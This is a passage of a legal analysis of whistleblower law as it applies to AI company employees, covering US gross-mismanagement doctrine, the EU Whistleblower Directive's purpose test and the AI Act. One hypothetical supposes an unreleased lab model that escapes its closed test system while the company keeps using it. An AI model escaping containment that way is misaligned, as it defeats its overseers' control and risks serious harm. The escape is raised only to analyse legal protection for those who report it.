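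At present, a company can escape liability if an official with the necessary authority ordered it to punish the worker. Under the bill, no executive branch official would have authority to request a reprisal. If an official requested one anyway, the head of the agency could propose discipline after receiving the inspector general's report. The bill would also stop employers from using an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute to keep a case out of court. A federal appeals court allowed this under current law in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020).

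Under the bill, workers who refuse an order would gain protection only if obeying would require them to violate a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant. An engineer could report a dangerous but lawful release, but could not rely on this provision to refuse to work on it.

The bill would help a little to settle whether a danger must be connected to a contract, because it moves danger into a separate item in section 4712, as in the defense statute. But in his summary, Burlison spoke of mismanagement, waste, abuse or danger "related to a contract or grant." An employer could quote him as evidence that every item, including danger, must have that link, though the bill's text should count for more than one member's summary.

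The Senate passed its version, S. 4631, by unanimous consent on May 21, 2026, as congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows. The House passed a companion bill, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on July 20, and took up an amended version of S. 4631 on November 30. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the chair ruled that the ayes had won the voice vote on the amended version, but a member objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the decision. The Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives' *Floor Activity Summary* (2026) for December 3 lists no action on the bill and shows legislative business resuming on December 8. If the House approves the amended version, the Senate will have to accept the changes before the bill can go to the president.

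The texts that passed in May and July differ on intelligence work. The current statutes exclude disclosures by contractors' employees that relate to an intelligence agency's activities, so those workers have to rely on a separate law. The Senate's text would remove the exclusion and the House's would keep it. The difference could become important for AI, because some of the most dangerous uses and tests of a model may be secret.

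It would matter even more if the government took over development of the most advanced AI. For that scenario, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes loosening the "substantial and specific danger" test in the 2013 defense act, which created section 4712. Workers could also be protected if they reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help a researcher who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of disaster and can't say exactly how it would happen. But almost any sincere safety memo might reduce the chance of a catastrophe slightly, so legislators would have to decide how large a reduction is enough.

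## Gross mismanagement and the exclusion of policy disagreement

Federal employees may report gross mismanagement even if nobody has broken a rule, but courts have interpreted the term much more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, mainly by excluding debatable policy decisions. A similar category may therefore be a poor fit for people who worry about lawful dangers from AI, even though a company that takes reckless but legal risks with its products is grossly mismanaged in the ordinary sense.

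### What the board's definition requires

The federal statute does not define gross mismanagement, so the Merit Systems Protection Board defines it as an action or inaction by management that creates "a substantial risk of significant adverse impact" on the agency's ability to accomplish its mission. The Federal Circuit's *Stevens v. Merit System Protection Board* quotes this definition from a 1996 decision.

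Suppose the manager of a national park's rescue service sends all four of its vehicles for repair in the same week of August. This is an action, but never having them repaired would also count, as inaction. The risk is substantial because hikers get lost most weeks in August, and it remains a risk even if nobody gets lost that week. The impact would be significant because the rescuers would have to walk, and it would affect the service's mission of finding people in time. If the manager had instead bought hats the staff disliked, morale might have suffered, but the rescues would have gone on as before.

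The mission matters because the definition measures harm to the agency's work rather than harm to the public. The two harms are almost the same for a rescue service, but they can differ for a business whose main purpose is to sell something.

### Twelve years of White v. Department of the Air Force

John White ran the off-duty education programs at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where outside colleges taught classes. In 1991 and early 1992 the Air Force was developing quality standards for these colleges in areas such as teachers' qualifications, classroom hours, placement tests and libraries. Colleges complained to White that the standards duplicated their accreditation, cost too much and were academically unsound. He passed on their complaints in February 1992, but the Air Force did nothing. At a meeting in May he repeated the criticisms and warned that some colleges might leave, which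 would deprive lower-ranking airmen of a chance to study. The next month the Air Force moved him to an administrative job for 120 days at the same pay, because his supervisor had supposedly lost confidence in his ability to support the standards.

An administrative judge rejected White's retaliation claim that October. In 1994 the full board reversed, reasoning that White knew the program well and that other employees in similar jobs shared his view of it. According to *White v. Lachance*, a brief the Department of Justice later filed in the Supreme Court, the board treated these two facts as conclusive. The board ruled for White again in 1996 and 1998. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, then appealed.

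In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that an employee's belief does not become reasonable just because colleagues share it. The Merit Systems Protection Board had to ask whether a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude that the government's actions were evidence of gross mismanagement. The observer is assumed to know the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out.

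The court wrote that the whistleblower law "is not a weapon in arguments over policy" and that policymakers can expect loyal service from subordinates who don't bear the responsibility. It also said the board should presume that officials do their jobs properly unless there is "irrefragable proof" that they didn't. Irrefragable means impossible to refute, and hardly any whistleblower has such proof. The court later accepted that whistleblowers don't need it. In 2012 Congress added the disinterested-observer test to the statute and made substantial evidence enough to overcome the presumption.

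When the case went back, an administrative judge again ruled for White, finding a substantial risk that the colleges would leave and that the Air Force's educational mission would suffer. The full board reversed in 2003. It said that merely debatable decisions are not gross mismanagement and that the error must also be blatant.

White appealed to the Federal Circuit and lost in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004). The court dropped the requirement that the error be blatant. It also rejected the government's argument that criticism of a policy is protected only if the policy is illegal or a gross waste of funds. But it held that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if the agency's error is "not debatable among reasonable people."

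White's evidence did not meet this test. He knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 institutions took part in the program, and some of the 13 objected only to particular standards. The court thought the Air Force's abandonment of the program by 1996 proved little, because the wisdom of a program can still be debatable when it ends. A 1995 Air Force report had called the benefits insignificant compared with the extra work and cost, but its author testified that reasonable experts could disagree. At oral argument, more than twelve years into the dispute over a 120-day reassignment, White's own lawyer admitted that they could.

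### Why so few lawful decisions qualify

White lost because the error had to be beyond debate and experts disagreed about the standards. White lost on this point even though the administrative judge had found that the case met every element of the board's working definition, including a substantial risk to the agency's mission.

Some parts of the 2004 opinion are more favorable to employees. An employee doesn't need to show that everyone opposed a policy, since "not every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person." A policy that was sensible when an agency adopted it can also become indefensible later and stay in place through inertia, or because nobody wants to admit that it failed. And the agency can't defeat a claim with information supporting the policy that the employee had no reasonable way of getting.

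This last point helps managers who explain their decisions. In a later Federal Circuit case, an employee named Elkassir objected when a manager added layers of review to the office's work. Elkassir admitted that he understood the reason, which was to reduce errors, but disagreed. The administrative judge concluded from this that he could not reasonably have believed the added review was gross mismanagement.

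The 2004 opinion applied the test "where a dispute is in the nature of a policy dispute," but *Stevens* states it as a requirement for gross mismanagement in general. Sending every rescue vehicle for repair at once, for example, is more a blunder than a policy. It would probably still pass the test, because no reasonable person would defend it, but a less obvious blunder might fail.

Employees do sometimes succeed. The 2004 opinion discusses *Coons v. Secretary of the Treasury*, in which an employee said the Internal Revenue Service had processed a large, fraudulent refund for a wealthy taxpayer under "highly irregular circumstances." The board called this a normal disagreement between managers, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit said the conduct, if it happened, would be gross mismanagement. Gilbert Employment Law's *Hearing Ordered in Whistleblowing Case* describes a 2008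 case in which the board found that Swanson, an employee of a federal small business office in Fort Worth, had evidence of a reasonable belief that an official had committed gross mismanagement.

Some exclusion for policy disagreement is necessary, or agencies would have trouble reassigning anyone who refused to carry out a policy. But disagreement about a warning is a poor measure of its importance. If a third of the engineers who have studied a dam think it will fail and the rest think it will hold, the question is debatable, and the public badly needs to hear from that third.

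Those engineers could report a danger instead. The Federal Circuit held in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008) that the debatability test does not apply to reports of danger. The board had used the test against a police chief who told a reporter about risks to public safety, so the court sent the case back. The following year, in *Miller v. Department of Homeland Security*, the board accepted that a report of danger may be protected even if a policy decision created the danger.

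The test also does not apply to reports of illegality. According to a footnote in the 2004 opinion, an employee can reasonably believe a violation has occurred even if lawyers could debate whether it has. Someone who reports a terrible but lawful decision must therefore meet a much higher standard than someone who reports a minor and doubtful breach of a regulation.

### The 2012 exclusion of policy decisions

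The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 mostly broadened protection for federal employees, but it also added a definition of "disclosure," now section 2302(a)(2)(D) of title 5. The definition excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority" unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication is evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement or another listed subject.

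The exclusion of policy disagreement is odd, because a report that had nothing to do with any of the protected subjects was not protected anyway. Its main practical value is to show that a complaint about policy can be protected. A meat inspector who says that annual inspections are a foolish idea has only expressed a view about policy, but an inspector who says that they will let contaminated meat reach schools has reported a danger created by that policy.

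The board read the exclusion this way in *Webb v. Department of the Interior* (2015), saying that general philosophical or policy disagreements with an agency are not protected unless they separately disclose one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. A footnote in *Webb* defined gross mismanagement as more than a merely debatable management decision, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Initial Decision* (2022) in the case of the microbiologist Emmenegger. Under the 2012 wording, an employee who alleges gross mismanagement must therefore still meet White's test, which requires showing why the policy is indefensible rather than just disagreeing strongly with it.

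One message can contain both policy disagreements and protected disclosures, and the Merit Systems Protection Board has to separate them. In the board's *Korb Initial Decision* (2016), a case against the board itself, the judge treated most of an employee's alleged disclosures as policy disputes but found that one was protected. By then the board had already given Korb back the job of producing its case reports and adjusted his performance standards.

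### A California dean and the limits of debate

California has adopted the federal rule for its own public employees. The leading decision is the California Court of Appeal's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012).

Pamela Mize-Kurzman, a college dean, told her superiors that she thought several practices were illegal. She said a vice president had interfered in a hiring process to help a favored candidate, and that a grant proposal reserved public scholarship money for Latino students. She also objected to a new policy letting students register while they owed fees, and to the removal of questions about citizenship and residency from application forms. The vice president reprimanded her for trying to cast herself "in the role of a whistleblower." The college later removed her as dean and made her a counselor.

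She sued under section 1102.5 and under a part of the Education Code that protects community college employees. That part, like the law for state employees, covers waste and incompetence as well as violations of law. The trial judge told the jury that neither statute protected "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters," and the jury found for the college.

The appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because this instruction was too broad. California courts could use the federal limit for claims that a policy was wasteful or incompetent, but not where the employee reasonably believed that the policy broke the law. In the dispute over student fees, for example, legal experts for the two sides disagreed at trial about whether the college had to turn away students who owed money. The policy's legality was therefore debatable, but the employee's belief that it was illegal could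 still be reasonable. The court said that allowing debate to defeat such claims would "eviscerate the reasonable belief standard" in many or most of them.

The court also rejected an instruction requiring her to prove she acted for the public good and not for personal reasons, because motive is irrelevant. But it approved an instruction that efforts to find out whether a practice is illegal are not protected disclosures. An employee who has only asked a lawyer whether a new policy is allowed may therefore have no claim yet.

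*Mize-Kurzman* is useful to private employees in California only if they believe the policy is illegal, because section 1102.5 does not cover waste or incompetence, even when the mistake is beyond debate.

### Public bodies in Ireland and Canada, companies in Australia

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act of 2014 covers workers in both the public and the private sector, but its category of "gross mismanagement" applies only to acts or omissions "by or on behalf of a public body." An engineer at an AI company's Dublin office therefore generally can't use it, though she could rely on other parts of the act, such as the one on danger to health or safety.

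Canada's Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act, which took effect in 2007, lists "gross mismanagement in the public sector" without defining it. The office that investigates such reports, the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, has published a list of factors for identifying it. Several closely follow the American cases, including a substantial risk to an organization's ability to carry out its mandate and serious errors "that are not debatable among reasonable people." The office also considers whether the wrongdoing was deliberate and whether it was systemic. A Canadian official who thinks a policy is disastrous may therefore face much the same difficulty as John White.

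Australia's Corporations Act goes further, protecting people who have reasonable grounds to suspect "misconduct, or an improper state of affairs or circumstances" in relation to a company. The act defines misconduct to include negligence and breach of duty, which removes much of the difficulty an American employee would have in arguing that carelessness violates a law. An "improper state of affairs" can also include conduct that is not illegal, as guidance from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the corporate regulator, accepts.

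Companies need some protection from minor complaints under such a broad law, and the Australian act excludes personal work-related grievances, such as a dispute over a promotion. It has no separate exclusion for debatable policies. But "improper" is vague, and a court could decide that a risky decision by well-informed directors was bad business but not improper.

### Cutting safety tests from months to days

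Suppose an AI company has spent four months testing each new model for dangerous abilities. The chief executive cuts this to six days so that the next model can come out before a competitor's. Neither the law nor the company's published safety framework sets a minimum testing time. The head of testing writes to the board that the cut is gross mismanagement, and the company fires her. No general American whistleblower law now covers private AI companies, but assume that one with the federal wording does.

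She has a good argument under the working definition. The company has cut testing time by 95 percent, and the only reason anyone has given her is the release date. If one of the tests has volunteers work with the model for three weeks, that test can't be shortened without changing it, so the company has in practice canceled it. Suppose the company's records also show that 17 of the last 20 serious flaws were found after the sixth day. She could then argue that the company is about to release a model with most of its flaws undiscovered. If the company describes its mission as building AI safely, this is a substantial risk to that mission.

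The company's lawyers would call it an ordinary business choice. They might say that automated tools now do in hours what once took weeks, that the new model closely resembles one the company has already tested thoroughly, and that the company can watch for misuse after release and withdraw the model. They could probably find experts to testify that six days is enough. They would also dispute her account of the mission, arguing that a company has to earn money and that if a competitor takes its customers, it may not survive to build anything safely.

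On most versions of these facts, the case law favors the company. Reasonable people disagree about how long to test an AI model, and she would have to show that this decision fell outside the range of reasonable disagreement. Under White, her colleagues' support would help only a little. If the chief executive had explained the reasons to her beforehand, the company could compare her to Elkassir, who understood his manager's reasons but disagreed with them.

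The record of past flaws is her best evidence because it came from the company itself and she had it when she wrote. If the chief executive had seen it and not addressed it, a court might find that no reasonable manager would have gone ahead. Her case would be even stronger if the company had already released two models after six-day tests, found serious flaws in both and kept the same schedule for a third. Shortening the tests the first time might have been a debatable experiment, but keeping them short after finding those flaws would be much harder to defend.

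The Australian act might suit her better, since she could report the shorter tests as negligence without having to prove that the error was beyond debate. The company would answer that the directors had weighed the risk and made a commercial decision.

Under the federal wording, if she complained that six days is too short, the company could bring in an expert who disagrees. A report that the company had canceled the volunteer trial, which found the worst flaw in its last model, would be harder to answer. If the company had promised that trial in its safety framework, she could also report a violation of SB 53, and the company could no longer defeat her claim just by showing that experts disagree about how much testing is enough.

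## The EU rule on conduct that defeats the purpose of the law

An employer can obey the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects some workers who report such conduct. The conduct can be legal, but it must defeat the purpose of an existing rule, so the directive does not cover a danger that no rule addresses.

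### Two kinds of breach

The directive sets minimum standards that all 27 member states had to put into national law. Article 2 limits these standards to breaches that affect the EU's finances, breaches of single-market rules (including those on competition, state aid and corporate tax), and breaches in ten fields: public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security.

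An annex lists the EU acts covered in the ten fields. If the EU amends or replaces one of them, the directive automatically applies to the new version. Member states may protect other reports, but they don't have to. A shop assistant who reports a colleague for stealing from the till therefore depends on national law for protection.

Article 5(1) defines a "breach" as an act or omission that is unlawful or would "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules" in these fields. The second half of this definition can be called the purpose test.

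Suppose an EU food safety act requires a laboratory test for every batch of smoked fish over 500 kilograms. A smokehouse that produces 900 kilograms a day starts labeling each day's output as two batches of 450, although all the fish comes from one supplier and goes through the same oven. If the act does not define "batch," the smokehouse may be within the law. A worker who reports the labeling can still rely on the purpose test, because the labeling defeats the act's purpose of keeping large amounts of untested fish out of shops.

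The owner who split one nursery into two on paper used the same trick. But national law normally governs nursery inspections, so the directive itself would probably not protect an employee who reported the split.

Lawmakers often anticipate such conduct and ban it. EU procurement law, for example, forbids public bodies to split a purchase to keep it below the value at which EU tendering rules apply. A clerk who reports a town for splitting an order of school desks into three to avoid those rules is reporting an unlawful act and does not need the purpose test.

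Under Article 6, workers need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and within the directive's scope. Their motives are irrelevant. The directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

### Potato starch, call centers and abuse of law

The purpose test comes from a doctrine called abuse of law, which courts have used mainly against companies that exploit tax and subsidy rules. The European Union explained in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give an act's reasons, that "breach" had to include abusive practices as defined by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Another recital covers corporate tax arrangements, which can distort competition and reduce the revenue of member states and the EU. Article 2 therefore expressly includes arrangements made to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the applicable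 corporate tax law.

In the *Emsland-Stärke* case, a German company exported starch products to Switzerland in 1987 and collected a European export subsidy. The goods then went straight back to Germany, unaltered and on the same transport. The company had met the formal conditions for the subsidy, but in 2000 the Court of Justice held that it could still lose the money if the purpose of the rules had not been achieved and the company had created those conditions artificially to get the subsidy.

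The court applied a similar test to tax in *Halifax* (2006). A British bank wanted to build call centers but could recover less than 5 percent of the value-added tax on the work. It routed the contracts through related companies so that the group could recover all of it. The court said that a scheme is abusive if the tax advantage is contrary to the purpose of the rules and is the scheme's essential aim. An activity is not abusive if it has an explanation other than the tax advantage.

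To find a rule's purpose, the Court of Justice looks at the wording, the surrounding provisions and the aims of the whole act. The recitals are often the best evidence, because EU lawmakers must state their reasons there, but a court cannot use a recital to override clear text. Many rules have more than one purpose. The 500-kilogram limit for smoked fish protects consumers and spares small producers the cost of testing. A smokehouse that really produces only 450 kilograms a day is using the limit as lawmakers intended.

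Employers could object that a law's purpose is too vague to give them fair notice. This objection is serious when a company is fined for an abusive arrangement, and the Court of Justice requires a clear legal basis for penalties. It is weaker against whistleblower protection, because protecting the person who reports an arrangement does not penalize or undo the arrangement.

Under the purpose test, a worker must still identify a rule whose purpose the company is defeating. Saying only that a product is dangerous and that EU law generally aims at safety does not meet this requirement. Even in *Green*, the aircraft parts case and the closest American decision, the inspector could cite a specific regulation.

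### How member states adopted the purpose test

Germany and Ireland included the purpose test in their national laws. The European Commission's 2024 report on the directive, reproduced by EU Monitor, found that several other member states had left it out, so their laws excluded reports of abuse, particularly in corporate tax. According to Nowers's *Conformity Check*, the report covered 24 of the 27 member states.

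The omission matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private employer. In a country that left out the purpose test, the smokehouse worker would have to persuade a court to interpret the national law in line with the directive, which courts can do only as far as that law's wording allows.

The Commission can take a member state to court for implementing a directive late or incorrectly. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) considered none of the 27 national laws fully compliant, but reported that by April 2026 the Commission had gone to court over delays but not over the laws' content. The Commission was then evaluating the directive, and NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, argued in a submission that the limits on the subjects covered had made it less effective.

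There appears to be no leading judgment yet on how the purpose test works in a whistleblower case, so it is unclear, for example, whether a worker needs grounds to think the employer intended to get around the rule. Article 5(1) does not mention intention, but the abuse cases that the recitals refer to require it.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, took effect in stages after August 2024. Its Article 87, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to reports of "infringements of this Regulation." Since August 2, 2026, the directive has therefore protected employees who report violations of the AI Act.

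The duties that matter most to frontier developers concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk," roughly the most capable ones. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

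In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the link to the directive.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Change made in July 2026 |
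|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | None |
| Protection for people who report infringements | August 2, 2026 | None |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | New |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | Delayed from August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | Delayed from August 2027 |

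Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an employee who reports missing documentation for one of these models may be describing something still allowed. The same applies to a report about hiring software until December 2027, unless the software also breaks another law, such as data protection law.

### The AI Office's whistleblower channel

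The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model's provider can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. The office can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

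eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadlines. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and reports on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. In the channel's first eight months, people who used it had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the directive did not yet automatically protect reports about the AI Act.

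The directive does not cover a report just because the AI Office accepts it. An engineer who reports a harmful practice knowing that it is legal may get confidentiality but no protection from dismissal. The Commission describes the AI Office's channel as a place to report "harmful practices or other violations," which someone could easily read as an invitation to report any harmful practice.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the protection applies if EU law governs the person's working relationship with the company. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about a model on sale in Europe, but would normally have to rely on American law if the company fired her. Section 1102.5 would not help if the release violated only the AI Act, because that section does not cover violations of foreign law.

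### Staying just below the compute threshold

Under Article 51 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed this in 2023, so the threshold matters most to smaller developers.

Suppose a developer in Paris plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 20 percent above the threshold. Its lawyers warn that the run would trigger the Article 55 duties, and its managers look for a way to avoid them. Whether the law protects an engineer who reports the managers' solution depends on what that solution is.

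The developer might simply reduce the run to 9.5 × 10^24, which is probably not a breach. The threshold exists partly to spare the providers of smaller models, and this developer has built one. It is in the same position as the smokehouse that really produces only 450 kilograms.

The developer might instead have a sister company use 4 × 10^24 operations to generate synthetic training data, then train the model with the remaining 8 × 10^24 and count only the operations used in that second step. This is probably unlawful, because the act counts the cumulative computation used for training, and one of its recitals includes synthetic data generation in that total. The engineer could report a plain infringement, since the developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the condition for systemic risk.

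The purpose test matters if the developer trains two models with 6 × 10^24 operations each and sells them as one product, with software that sends each question to the better model. Each model is below the threshold, and the act classifies each model separately. But if the pair performs like the single model the developer had planned, the public faces much the same risk without the assessment that model would have required. A message from a manager reading "split it so we stay under 10^25" would be good evidence that the arrangement was artificial. The developer might answer that two small models are cheaper to run than one large one. If that is true, *Halifax* suggests there was no abuse, though the engineer may still have had reasonable grounds to suspect it.

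Even then, she may not need the purpose test. The threshold creates only a presumption, and a model below it still counts as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. These provisions make the threshold harder to evade. They are also good evidence of its purpose, because they show that lawmakers cared about what a model can do and used computation as a convenient estimate of it.

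The engineer's employer could also argue that Article 87 covers only "infringements," and that an arrangement that complies with the letter of the AI Act doesn't infringe it. The AI Act is not among the six acts that had amended the directive by the end of 2024, so whether the directive applies to it depends largely on that word. The engineer has the better argument, because Article 87 applies the directive without excluding any part of its definition of a breach. But no one can safely rely on that argument until a court settles the question.

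### Dangers before a model reaches the market

The purpose test does not cover dangers that the AI Act leaves out. Article 2(8), in AGORA's copy of the act, excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

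Suppose the Paris developer trains a much more powerful model and keeps it for its own researchers. In tests, the model finds ways out of the closed computer system it runs in, and the company keeps using it with the same safeguards. An engineer thinks it could escape and cause serious damage. If the company has no plan to sell the model or offer a service based on it, she will have trouble naming a duty in the AI Act that the company is avoiding.

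The whistleblower could argue that the act as a whole aims at a high level of protection for health and safety, and that the company is defeating this aim. The company would reply that the directive refers to the purpose of "the rules," and that lawmakers deliberately left research outside them. The company's argument is stronger because the exclusion allows it to keep a model in the laboratory. Splitting one model into two in order to sell it would be different, because that would avoid a rule that otherwise applies.

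The exclusion has limits. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk, and it can learn this before training ends. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, the engineer could therefore report a missing notification well before the release, but her report would not be about the danger of an escape.

### Lawful tax returns and freedom of expression

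Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees freedom of expression, can also protect whistleblowers, even when the conduct they report neither breaks a rule nor defeats the purpose of one. The leading recent case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). This court, in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU.

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, which obtained very favorable tax agreements for multinational companies. An auditor had already leaked thousands of pages about these agreements to a journalist. After seeing the news coverage, Halet gave the same journalist fourteen tax returns and two covering letters in late 2012. PwC dismissed him, and Luxembourg's courts convicted him and fined him €1,000. The courts accepted that he acted in good faith, but thought his documents added little to the debate and that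 the harm to PwC outweighed the documents' value.

The Strasbourg court held by twelve votes to five that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It weighed six factors:

- whether he could have used another channel
- whether the information was authentic
- whether he acted in good faith
- how much the public interest gained from the disclosure
- what harm the disclosure did
- how severe the punishment was

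The tax practices were legal in Luxembourg. The court accepted that whistleblowers may disclose conduct that is lawful but "reprehensible," and even some matters that are only controversial, though the public interest is weaker than it is for illegal conduct. Because the practices were legal and part of PwC's normal business, Halet's managers could not have been expected to stop them, and the court accepted that he could go straight to the media. It also found that the returns of well-known companies had helped ordinary people understand a technical subject. The public interest in the disclosure outweighed the harm to PwC and its clients, the theft of the documents and the breach of professional secrecy.

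Halet might have lost under the directive, had it existed in 2012. He would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the arrangements defeated the purpose of the applicable tax law, but Luxembourg's tax authorities had approved the agreements. The directive also protects public disclosures only under certain conditions, such as when earlier reports brought no proper response or the public faces imminent danger.

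On the other hand, the directive is more predictable. A worker can check its list of fields before speaking, and a bad motive does not remove the protection. The Strasbourg court considers motive and weighs each case individually, so a worker can hardly predict the result. Halet waited more than ten years for his result. His complaint was also against the state that had convicted him. Someone fired by a private company would first have to sue in the national courts, and could complain to Strasbourg only if those courts failed to protect her.

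The engineer who fears that the Paris model will escape could use this argument if the company fired her, because the argument does not depend on the AI Act. A court could regard running the model with weak safeguards as reprehensible even if it is legal, and the public has an obvious interest in knowing. But the court would also weigh the harm from her disclosure. She would have a much stronger case if she described the test results and the company's response than if she published the method the model used to get out.

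## How the amount of safety regulation decides what AI employees can report

Where a whistleblower law covers only reports of legal violations, what a worker can report depends mostly on other laws. Adding a safety duty expands what workers can report, and repealing it reverses that, even if nobody amends the whistleblower law.

In 2015 the federal Department of Transportation required electronically controlled brakes on certain long trains carrying flammable liquids, such as oil, starting in 2021. It repealed the requirement in 2018. If the rule had stayed in place, an inspector who complained in 2022 that one of these trains lacked the brakes would have been reporting a violation. Because of the repeal, the same complaint would have described a train that met the rules, even though its cargo and route were the same.

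### Nuclear power, aviation and rail

In industries with many safety rules, requiring whistleblowers to report a violation of law excludes fewer warnings, because most serious dangers involve a violation of some rule. Nuclear power, aviation and rail each have their own federal whistleblower statute.

The nuclear statute, quoted in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, protects a worker who tells the employer about an alleged violation of the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act. Those two acts contain few engineering details, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule in the eCFR also protects reports of "possible violations of requirements imposed under either of those statutes." Those requirements include the commission's many technical regulations.

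The aviation statute covers violations of any "order, regulation, or standard" of the Federal Aviation Administration, according to OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. California's shorter list mentions neither orders nor standards. The aviation statute also applies to suppliers of aircraft manufacturers, so an inspector in Richard Green's position would not have to rely on a public-policy claim today. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects reports of violations of federal railroad safety law and of gross misuse of federal railroad funds, according to LawAI.

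All three industries also have broad duties that work like general duty clauses.

| Industry | Violations a worker may report | A broad duty among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The two nuclear acts and requirements imposed under them | Promptly find and correct "conditions adverse to quality" |
| Aviation | FAA orders, regulations and standards, and other federal aviation safety laws | Do not endanger people by operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner" |
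| Rail | Federal railroad safety laws and rules | Use a locomotive only if it is safe to operate "without unnecessary danger of personal injury" |

A nuclear plant technician who sees managers ignore a cracked safety pump for months can therefore report a violation even if no rule mentions cracks in that kind of pump. The broad duties still have limits. The aviation duty in the table concerns how someone operates an aircraft, so an engineer worried about a design that has never flown would need to cite something else. The rail duty covers locomotives but not the tank cars behind them. But the rail statute also protects some reports of hazards that break no rule, so the inspector who complained about the brakes might have been protected anyway.

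In 2024, AI developers were subject to general laws on fraud, consumer protection and workplace safety, but no American statute required them to keep their models from helping someone kill large numbers of people.

### The letter of June 2024

Thirteen current and former AI company employees complained about this gap in an open letter that June. Eleven had worked or were still working at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in the letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity," whereas many of the risks that concerned them were "not yet regulated." They added that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems but had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share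 it with civil society.

The letter asked for promises from companies rather than a new statute. Companies would stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They would let employees raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels failed. These promises would have been useful, but a company that broke one would usually be violating its own policy or a contract, and section 1102.5 does not cover such violations.

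According to LawAI, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke a rule requiring such agreements to exempt reports to the SEC about securities violations. The whistleblowers could therefore accuse OpenAI of breaking the law by silencing people, but they could not cite a violation for most of the dangers those people wanted to discuss.

One of the obligations to share information with the government ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked an executive order that President Biden had issued in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. The department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 but had not finished it when the order was revoked. An employee who learned in spring 2025 that the company was keeping a bad test result from the government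 could no longer cite the order.

### Biological weapons and the law before 2026

LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show the model could help someone make biological weapons. Suppose this happened in April 2025 at a privately held company in California, and the company fired a tester for reporting the results to the state's emergency services office.

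Under section 1102.5, she needed a law that the release might have violated. The closest was probably the federal ban on biological weapons, which makes it a crime to develop one or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organization do so. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people, and hopes none of them misuses it, does not knowingly help any particular organization. A tester without legal training might still have believed the release was illegal, but if she had read the statute, she would have struggled to call that belief reasonable.

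Sarbanes-Oxley would not have protected her either, because the company had no publicly traded shares. Even at a public company, she would have needed to connect the release to fraud or a breach of an SEC rule.

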